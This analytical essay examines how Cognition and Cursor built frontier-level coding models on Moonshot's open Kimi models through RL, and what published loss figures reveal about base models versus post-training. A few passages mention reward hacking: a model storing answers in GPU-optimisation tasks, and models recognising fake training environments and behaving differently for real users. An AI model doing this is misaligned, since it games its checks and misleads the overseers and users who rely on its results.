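On 10 September 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the model SWE-2. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company skipped pretraining by starting from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released in July, and trained it further with RL. If a strong starting model and a competent round of RL are enough to reach the frontier, a company like Cognition should be able to get there without a frontier lab's budget.

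The test is imperfect because Moonshot had already given K3 extensive RL, much of it on coding. Cognition's results therefore measure what its RL added to Moonshot's, and some of K3's strength as a starting point came from RL that Moonshot paid for.

### What Moonshot had already done

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. Its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that better architecture, data and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor, K2.

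According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot thinks the size mattered because open developers have advanced quickly in RL and long reasoning while leaving their base models at around a trillion parameters. If they all keep applying better post-training to base models of the same size, Moonshot expects their models to converge with one another and fall further behind the best closed ones. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments support this view, since the best amount of pretraining rose with the budget there too.

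After pretraining Kimi K3, Moonshot used supervised fine-tuning, RL and distillation. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* says the RL stage produced nine complete models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. The effort level controls how long the model works before answering. Each problem has a token budget, and an attempt that exceeds it scores −1. Moonshot started with the largest budget and lowered it during training to get the lower-effort models. This presumably cost less than nine separate runs.

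It then distilled the nine into one, using a reward from the matching specialist for each token:

reward = log(specialist's probability ÷ final model's probability)

with a cap on extreme values. If the specialist would have chosen a token 40% of the time and the final model only 10%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. With the probabilities reversed, it is −1.4.

For agent tasks, Moonshot ran each rollout in a small virtual machine because agents had crashed the lighter containers it tried. A machine can spend about 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model to generate output, so Moonshot built software that saves the machine in 133 milliseconds, frees its processor and memory, and resumes it in 49 milliseconds. Training and testing used 51.2 million of these machines. Moonshot also had to account for cheating when it designed the scoring. In one set of tasks that involved speeding up GPU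 programs, the model lost points for tricks such as storing the answer to an input it had seen before.

K3's RL probably cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, unless rollouts typically ran to a million tokens. That is far more than DeepSeek's $294,000, but less than the hundreds of millions Amodei had forecast. The estimate is rough because Moonshot gave no training cost when it launched K3. With 104 billion active parameters, 10% utilisation and a price of $2 per GPU-hour, RL costs about $4.70 per million tokens. If each of the 51.2 million machines had hosted one rollout of 100,000 tokens (an invented length), the total would be about $24 million. There were fewer rollouts than machines, however, because many machines hosted tests or were copies made for scoring. The technical report also lists a few hundred GPUs for an RL experiment with million-token rollouts. Renting 300 GPUs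 costs about $430,000 a month, so nine models at a month each would cost $3.9 million.

### What Cognition added

Cognition wanted a model that was cheap to use as well as capable, so it charged the model for its own costs during training. The reward for a rollout is

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the rollout's cost, and λ is the weight given to that cost. Each effort level has its own λ.

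Suppose λ is 0.05 per dollar at high effort and 0.3 at low effort (both values are invented). A success that costs $1 gets a reward of 0.95 at high effort and 0.70 at low effort. Spending another $2 lowers the reward by 0.10 at high effort, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. At low effort, the same $2 must raise the chance by more than 60 points, so the model learns to stop sooner.

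A model's cost–performance curve plots its success rate against its cost at each effort level. The curve flattens as cost rises, so the reward S(C) − λC is highest where the slope equals λ. At that point, the gain in success from an extra dollar equals the added penalty. Cognition set λ for each effort level to the slope of K3's own curve at that level. K3 therefore started at the best point on its existing curve and could increase its reward only by solving more tasks for the same money or the same tasks for less. A larger λ would have pushed high effort toward low effort. Setting λ this way also let Cognition train every level in a single run, whereas Moonshot had used separate specialists.

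Cognition changed the baseline as well. GRPO compares each attempt with the plain average of its group, while Cognition weights the average by length. Take a correct attempt of 10,000 tokens and a failed one of 30,000. Their plain average is 0.5, so an update that treats every token equally pushes 10,000 tokens up by 0.5 and 30,000 down by 0.5, which is a large net push downward. If the weights are simply the lengths, the average is 0.25 and the two sides balance:

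10,000 × 0.75 = 30,000 × 0.25

Cognition found that this made training significantly more stable.

Beyond what K3's weights provided, it also tripled its number of RL environments, added instructions to tasks so that the model would learn to follow them, and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to make its automatic checks harder to fool.

Training K3 also takes a lot of hardware. Applied Compute, another company that has trained it, needed one or two servers of Nvidia B300 chips just to generate rollouts with 4-bit weights, and would have needed four servers with 16-bit weights. Its training software originally used 12 bytes of ordinary memory per parameter, or about 34 terabytes for K3, before engineers cut that by up to a third.

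A developer with modest aims can do a much smaller training run. LMSYS (2026), a group that builds software for running language models, trained K3 for 12 hours with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. K3's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is suspiciously low, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same exam in January 2025 and K3 is a far stronger model. The test settings, perhaps a tight limit on response length, probably lowered K3's starting score. If so, the RL mostly recovered an ability that Moonshot had already trained.

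### Two readings of SWE-2's scores

Cognition published results on four coding benchmarks. The results include scores for SWE-1.7, its previous model, and the two strongest closed models in its comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
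| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7% | 68.5% | 73.0% | 67.4% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6% | 21.5% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

Cognition's RL added between 4.5 and 5.8 points on every benchmark. On FrontierCode, it closed 87% of K3's gap to Fable 5.1 and 64% of its gap to Astra. SWE-2 also cost 64% less to run than Fable 5.1. Judging by the first three rows alone, a company seems able to reach the frontier of coding with a downloaded model and a good round of RL.

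On Terminal-Bench 4, the same 5.8 points closed about a sixth of the gap to each of the two leaders, and SWE-2 still solved fewer than half as many tasks as either. It came first on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but all the leading models score around 90% there, so the test barely separates them. Developers have also had longer to build training tasks that resemble the older version.

FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the Main score covers the 100 hardest of 150 tasks, each graded on a weighted checklist, and that a submission gets zero if it fails any essential requirement. Epoch AI takes the results from Cognition's leaderboard, so its chart does not independently verify them. A company that writes both a test and its own training tasks is likely to apply the same standard of good code to both. However, Cognition can't have designed the benchmark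 to favor open models, because on the first version, described in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the best open model scored 16% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%.

Money alone doesn't explain the ranking on Terminal-Bench 4 either. Grok 4.6 scored 20.3%, below both K3 and SWE-2, although xAI had trained an earlier Grok with RL "at pretraining scale" on one of the world's largest clusters.

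Comparing SWE-2 with SWE-1.7 helps separate Cognition's work from Moonshot's. Cognition built on SWE-1.7's training recipe for SWE-2 but started from K3, which has nearly three times as many parameters as SWE-1.7's starting model. K3 beat SWE-1.7 on all four benchmarks before Cognition trained it. The change of starting model accounted for 30.8 of the 35.3 points SWE-2 gained over SWE-1.7 on DeepSWE, and 13.9 of the 19.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's new RL contributed more than the change of starting model only on FrontierCode. K3's advantage comes from Moonshot's RL as well as its larger base, so these figures don't isolate the effect of pretraining, but they do suggest that a follower's progress depends heavily on which model it can download.

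### Cursor spends more than the base model cost

SWE-2 might have gained little from RL because Cognition did too little of it. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used much more. Its Composer 1.5 had 20 times as much RL as the model before it, on the same pretrained base. According to the agency Digital Applied (2026), Cursor said that post-training this model took more compute than pretraining the base had. By contrast, when Nvidia built on Llama in 2025, its RL took less than 1% of the compute Meta had used for pretraining.

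Cursor switched to Kimi K2.5 for Composer 2, which it released in March 2026. K2.5 is an earlier open model from Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor chose it after testing candidates, partly on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model under a commercial agreement through Fireworks AI, which also hosts the RL, so Cursor could rent some of the infrastructure.

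Before starting RL, Cursor continued pretraining K2.5 on a mix of mostly code data. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pretraining loss this way improved the results of the later RL. Shen and colleagues had found the same relationship in much smaller models.

Composer 2.5 followed in May from the same K2.5 checkpoint. A blog post by Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, cites a Cursor graphic that attributes about 85% of the model's total compute to Cursor's own training. That would be 85 ÷ 15, or 5.7 times everything Moonshot had put into the model. Suppose Moonshot had used 15 trillion tokens (an assumption, though a typical amount for pretraining). Then

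6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and Cursor's share would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $2 an hour, that costs $37 million at 25% utilisation and $92 million at 10%. The estimate depends on a second-hand percentage and a guessed number of tokens, but it is hard to bring it down to the price of an academic project. For Cursor, the free base model was the small part of the bill.

The spending produced a strong specialised model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents and rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price. Cursor trained it for one product, in environments built to match that product. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano explains that the match has to be close because a model can sometimes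 recognise a fake environment. It then learns tricks that earn reward there and behaves differently for real users.

Cursor's next step may be better evidence than any of these scores. After putting most of Composer 2.5's compute into post-training, Cursor is training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, instead of announcing more RL on K2.5. That would make sense if Cursor thought its borrowed base was holding it back, but also if it no longer wanted to depend on a Chinese supplier and had just gained access to a cluster equivalent to a million H100s. The decision therefore doesn't establish whether the base was the limit.

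### Three months behind, or eight

SWE-2 and Composer are coding models. For open-weight models in general, analysts measure how long they lag behind closed models by checking when a closed model first reached the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open models lagged on 3 December, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day afterwards because no better open model appeared.

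The lag at release has varied a good deal.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

In January 2025, Patel and colleagues expected that matching a leading model would soon take longer than it had taken R1. On this measure, both Kimi models needed less time than R1, while the best American open model, Ergo, needed more, even though Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world.

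Small differences in score can correspond to large differences in time. Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, and is 14 points behind K3.1 Pro. Those 14 points amount to 84 days because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. These are public release dates, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case followers are further behind the labs than the release dates indicate.

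Most other measures give longer lags. On its own general index, Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in score about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can do tasks

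2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one. A user whose tasks take a person less than eight hours might not notice. For a lab that wants its model to run long experiments by itself, the difference is substantial.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for Epoch AI in October 2026 and found that the best open one, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Part of the difference from Raschka's three months is timing, because K3.1 Pro came out in November, after Barry's comparison, but the subject probably accounts for more. A follower can score well on a general index by being good at what most benchmarks test, which is now largely coding, while a narrow index shows the areas it has neglected.

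The choice of benchmark has misled people before. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka reported a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin didn't believe the projection. He repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that their average lag had stayed flat at just under five months for the whole period.

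How far open models trail also seems to depend on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are secret. Open models trailed by 4–6 months on the public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the private ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), finds that open models catch up in half the time with each generation. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), uses different benchmarks for each, and measures how long an open model takes to match the *first* closed model of an era. Open models can match that first model sooner in each era and still stay four months behind the newest one, because the leading labs have kept improving their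 models.

### Why followers catch up so fast

Published methods are the least disputed explanation. K3 uses a memory-saving form of attention from DeepSeek-V2 and an improved version of DeepSeek-V3's method for balancing work across the network. Moonshot released much of the code for K3's attention, training communications and virtual machines. This sharing explains well why open developers stay close to one another, but it explains less about how they keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish far less. Denain and Wu suggest that developers following those two companies rely on rumours, on studying how a model behaves, and on knowing that something can be done. Cloutier and colleagues also emphasise reverse-engineering, and doubt that any advance stays secret for long.

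Distillation is the most disputed explanation. Anthropic attributes more of it to MiniMax than to DeepSeek or Moonshot. At an assumed 5,000 generated tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly took from Claude would have cost about $1 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. That would be a bargain for any follower if the exchanges saved it even a few large experiments.

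The release dates limit how much distillation can explain. According to Raschka, Fable 5 came out on 9 June and K3 launched on 16 July. Five weeks is very little time to collect Fable 5's outputs and train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on them, so K3 must have got most of its ability from other sources, which could have included older Claude models. SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode, but Fable 5.1 had come out only nine days earlier, so Cognition can't have got that result by copying it.

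*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot built all nine of K3's specialist teachers in-house. That rules out a teacher from another company in the last stage of training, but who wrote the examples for the earlier fine-tuning remains unknown.

K3's score on the long programming tasks of SWE Marathon also suggests that Moonshot used its own RL, since imitation alone probably wouldn't produce it. The models distilled in early 2025 generally scored below their teachers until developers added RL. In Moonshot's launch table, Kimi (2026), K3 scores 42.0, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 40.0, GPT-5.6 Sol at 39.0 and Fable 5 at 35.0. However, Moonshot chose the benchmarks for the table, and K3 trails Fable 5 on most of the others.

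Followers may also need fewer experiments, though MiniMax's and Z.ai's spending is not clear evidence either way. Cognition and Cursor clearly saved money by not pretraining a large model themselves. At 30% utilisation and $2 an hour, pretraining a model like K3 costs about $1.2 million per trillion tokens, so a normal run of 5 to 50 trillion tokens would cost $6–59 million. The experiments behind such a run could easily cost several times as much as the run itself.

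Followers may not have caught up as far as the scores suggest, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. The lag on private benchmarks is nearly twice the lag on public ones, and SWE-2 ranked first on one version of Terminal-Bench but got only half the leaders' score on another. Moonshot acknowledges a "noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leading closed models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K3 scores 43.5% and Fable 5 scores 53.3%. Private benchmarks may also test different skills from public ones, so deliberate or accidental training for the test may not explain the whole difference between the two lags.

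These explanations are largely compatible. Published methods and free base models account for much of the real catching up. Distillation probably speeds it up, though nobody outside the companies can measure by how much, and public benchmarks make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. None of these explanations requires followers to spend as much on RL as the leaders do, but followers still need leaders to follow and someone willing to release a large model for free.

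User feedback may give closed labs an advantage that followers can't get by downloading an open model. Lambert's essay *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead with RL based directly on feedback from their users, and argues that the long-run gap will depend more on economics than on ability. A lab with more paying users gets both more feedback and more money. Cursor is one of the few followers that could also use RL this way, because it has many programmers as users.

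The supply of free models isn't guaranteed either. Mozilla reports that over six weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government debated a ban and decided against it, and a major American lab resumed releasing open weights.

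## Late 2026, published loss figures separate the base model from reinforcement learning

Anyone can test Kimi K3 and SWE-2 side by side and see what Cognition's RL added. Outsiders could not do the same with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the two companies release only finished products and, until late 2026, kept the quality of their base models private. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied with the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

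In a debate over how labs could agree to slow down, Pachocki proposed limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan argued that loss misses too much. Because loss depends only on the base model, their figures also help show how much of each lab's progress came from better base models and how much from later training.

### How to read a loss figure

To measure loss, a developer runs a base model on text it hasn't seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Then

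loss = (1.61 + 0.69 + 0.51) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.94

GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.904), or 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

A model's loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI used a fixed set of code from its own codebase, while Anthropic used its own code and its own units. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. On OpenAI's scale, that figure would absurdly make it a far better base model than GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. The loss figures themselves can be compared only between models from the same lab.

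Kaplan set the losses against scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. Epoch AI created the public version, ECI, using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the form that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies to maths questions, a model's chance of a right answer is

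1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1 and the model is two units above the difficulty, it succeeds 88% of the time. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones exactly. For scale, GPT-5 scores about 20 points higher on the public index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released about 14 months earlier.

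### The same loss with different scores

Kaplan's main comparisons, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them, involve seven models.

| Model | Pretraining loss (own lab's scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

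OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of what OpenAI would have needed to match o3 without RL for reasoning. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both ordinary chat models, so the 10-point gap between them comes mostly from GPT-4.5's better base model, which has a loss 0.028 lower. If that ratio of points to loss held, a chat model would need a loss about 0.062 below GPT-4o's to match o3. The loss of OpenAI's models was falling by about 0.022 a year at the time, so matching o3 through pretraining alone would have taken almost three years, whereas OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

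RL was therefore the much faster route in 2024 and 2025. It was probably also cheaper, since Epoch AI estimates that tripling a small post-training budget at the time helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. But neither company published how much compute these models used, so outsiders can't calculate the cost per point.

The table also suggests that RL on the old base couldn't have carried OpenAI to where it is now. OpenAI almost certainly used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and the gain was 6.5 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, another 27.4 points up. At 6.5 points per tenfold increase, that would take

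10^(27.4 ÷ 6.5) ≈ 16,000 times o3's RL compute

If o3's RL took 10²⁴ FLOP, as Epoch AI's forecast assumed, the result is about 30 times Epoch's estimate for all of Grok 4's training. One pair of models is a weak basis for estimating a slope, and part of the 6.5 points came from longer thinking. Still, the result is so large that much of the gain since o3 must have come from better base models, more efficient RL or both.

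### What else changed between the models

RL wasn't the only difference between models with equal loss. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher on the index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic had a reasoning model, so ordinary post-training can also raise index scores. The reasoning model 3.7 Sonnet added another 7.6 points. In Ord's comparison of 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, longer thinking accounted for 63–92% of the gain on three benchmarks. If the same split held for the index, which nobody has measured, RL would have added only 0.6 to 2.8 points at a fixed length of thinking. The rest would come from the extra thinking, which 3.6 Sonnet couldn't have used well without RL.

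Equal loss is also weaker evidence of a shared base model than it looks, because a lab could improve the base a good deal by continuing pretraining on biology or law without changing how well it predicts the lab's own code. But unequal loss would have been strong evidence against a shared base, so the figures lend some support to Kourabi and Patel's claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base of GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

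This is the clearest public evidence that a lab can lead for a while through RL alone if it starts from a strong base model. For weaker base models, the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are still the closest thing to a test.

### In 2026 both numbers moved

Anthropic's base models and its scores have both improved since then. 机器之心's account of Kaplan's charts includes three unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally.

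| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The best and worst models by loss are also the best and worst by score, but the relation is loose for the models in between. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 though its loss was only 0.002 lower, while Fable 5.2 scored only 2 points higher than Opus 5.5 with a loss reduction three times as large. The unreleased August model has a better base than Opus 5.5 but scores lower, perhaps because Anthropic had done less post-training on it.

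Because both stages changed at once, the figures no longer separate their effects. A better base model could raise the score directly, or it could make the same RL produce a larger gain, as in the chess results. Distinguishing these effects would require scores for each base model before and after a fixed amount of RL, which neither lab has published.

Anthropic's scores for its own models and for OpenAI's aren't strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in the best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration customers get. This affects Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the comparisons among OpenAI's models.

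### Pachocki's case for the base model

Pachocki sees the many methods of modern AI, including RL, as "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that a model gets from learning to predict text. He describes a model that predicts well as a good compressor. With an ideal encoding, a token the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. A lower loss therefore means a smaller file. If both models split the text into tokens the same way, GPT-6.2 Astra would compress OpenAI's test code to about 84% of the size GPT-4o needs.

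To compress code well, a model has to learn whatever makes the code predictable, such as what a function is for or which bug a programmer is about to fix. That is the reason to expect a single loss figure to track many abilities. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki adds that loss doesn't hit a maximum as exam-style benchmark scores do, that it may be an early sign of abilities no one has tested for yet, and that a lab can measure it before RL begins.

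His evidence is that important abilities appeared at successively lower levels of loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He also reports that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its loss, so at least on this measure, a lab can't make up for a weaker predictor by giving it more time to think.

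In OpenAI's post, Pachocki also expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model has already reached 0.732. But he matched levels of loss to abilities after seeing the abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. o1 and o3 are a large exception to the pattern, since reasoning at their level arrived with no improvement in loss.

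Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less about loss than their proposals suggest. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit. He argues that loss misses RL, and that a lab could easily make its loss look worse on purpose without customers noticing, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of pretraining. He also expects that a lab held to a limit on loss would take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much harder with RL. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because a flaw in any one of Anthropic's thousands of RL environments can teach a model bad habits.

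That last prediction bears on cost because Kaplan, who knows Anthropic's internal results, evidently believes that a lab can replace some pretraining with RL and stay competitive. He doesn't say how much RL it would take to replace a given amount of pretraining.

### A sevenfold speed-up in pretraining

In the short run, the speed-up is in OpenAI's base models. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's chart, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The drop in the nine months after February would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. 机器之心 reports that METR puts the speed-up at roughly 4 to 10 times.

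The rise in OpenAI's capability scores didn't speed up nearly as much as the fall in loss. Loss may simply be a poor guide to capability, but the earlier comparisons suggest another explanation. From 2024 to late 2025, RL raised the scores while loss barely changed. If pretraining then produced some of the gains that had been coming from RL, scores could keep rising at a similar pace while loss fell several times faster than before.

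One doubt about the size of the speed-up involves tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old tokenizer split a piece of code into 1,000 tokens with a total loss of 900, and the new one splits it into 950. An equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.90 to about 0.95, which would look like losing two years of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected switch in 2024 would therefore make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it couldn't explain the steep fall since February.

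OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. A fixed set of OpenAI's code could also favour recent models if they have learned from newer code in a similar style.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check, since they come from a different company and different code. Its models' loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to the unreleased November model, it fell by 0.025 in seven months, or about 0.043 a year, which is about 2.4 times as fast. The recent rate is based on a few models and mixes released with unreleased ones. Like OpenAI's figures, it shows the decline speeding up, but by much less.

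The amount of compute behind the improvement is unknown. Raschka takes OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining hasn't hit a plateau, but would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. If the compute grew sevenfold too, base models are quickly getting more expensive. If it hardly grew, OpenAI has found better methods, and trailing labs may be able to copy them.

### Why did Anthropic speed up?

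Anthropic's capability scores have climbed faster since late 2025, and people disagree about whether the cause is heavier RL or the use of its unreleased models in research. The cause matters for which labs can reach the frontier, because a lab with a good recipe and enough chips can adopt heavier RL, but it can't easily buy access to a rival's unreleased models.

METR had the best access, with a small team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research,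 and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

The speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. The attribution to AI is even less certain, because outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". In METR's favour, its team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

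The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. The best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the speedup came from OpenAI's models and not Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, after which it caught up with OpenAI and passed it. Each lab has doubled its pace only once, whereas the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024 if AI assistance had sped up the whole field on top of reasoning. Anthropic's doubling could therefore be the same jump that OpenAI got from large-scale RL, a year or so late.

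Anthropic gained 10.5 AECI points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, or 1.3 a month. The AECI scores fit well with a scenario in which it kept that pace until October 2025 and then doubled it once.

| Month in 2026 | Predicted by one doubling | Actual AECI |
|---|---|---|
| June | 172.0 | 169.9 (Fable 5) |
| August | 177.3 | 175.8 (unreleased) |
| September | 179.9 | 181.8 (unreleased) |
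| November | 185.1 | 186.3 (unreleased) |

The predictions are all within about 2 points of the actual scores. The actual scores rise slightly faster than the predicted ones, as they would if the acceleration were still growing, but four models are too few to tell. The fit also doesn't show what caused the acceleration, since AI assistance could have doubled the pace too.

The weakest step in nostalgebraist's argument is the timing of RL at Anthropic. The company released 3.7 Sonnet, a model with reasoning, in February 2025, about eight months before the change in trend. The argument therefore holds only if Anthropic kept its RL small until late 2025, and there are no public figures to check that. METR saw Anthropic's training compute and ruled out its growth as the cause of the change, but that test could have missed a shift of existing chips from pretraining to RL.

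Kaplan's loss figures suggest that RL isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI's loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to o3, but Anthropic's fell from 0.279 to 0.250 between 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, and to 0.225 by November, so its base models were improving as well. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested one way this could happen. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which could mean that the model was five times larger and that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating the jump. He also listed chance and catching up as possible explanations.

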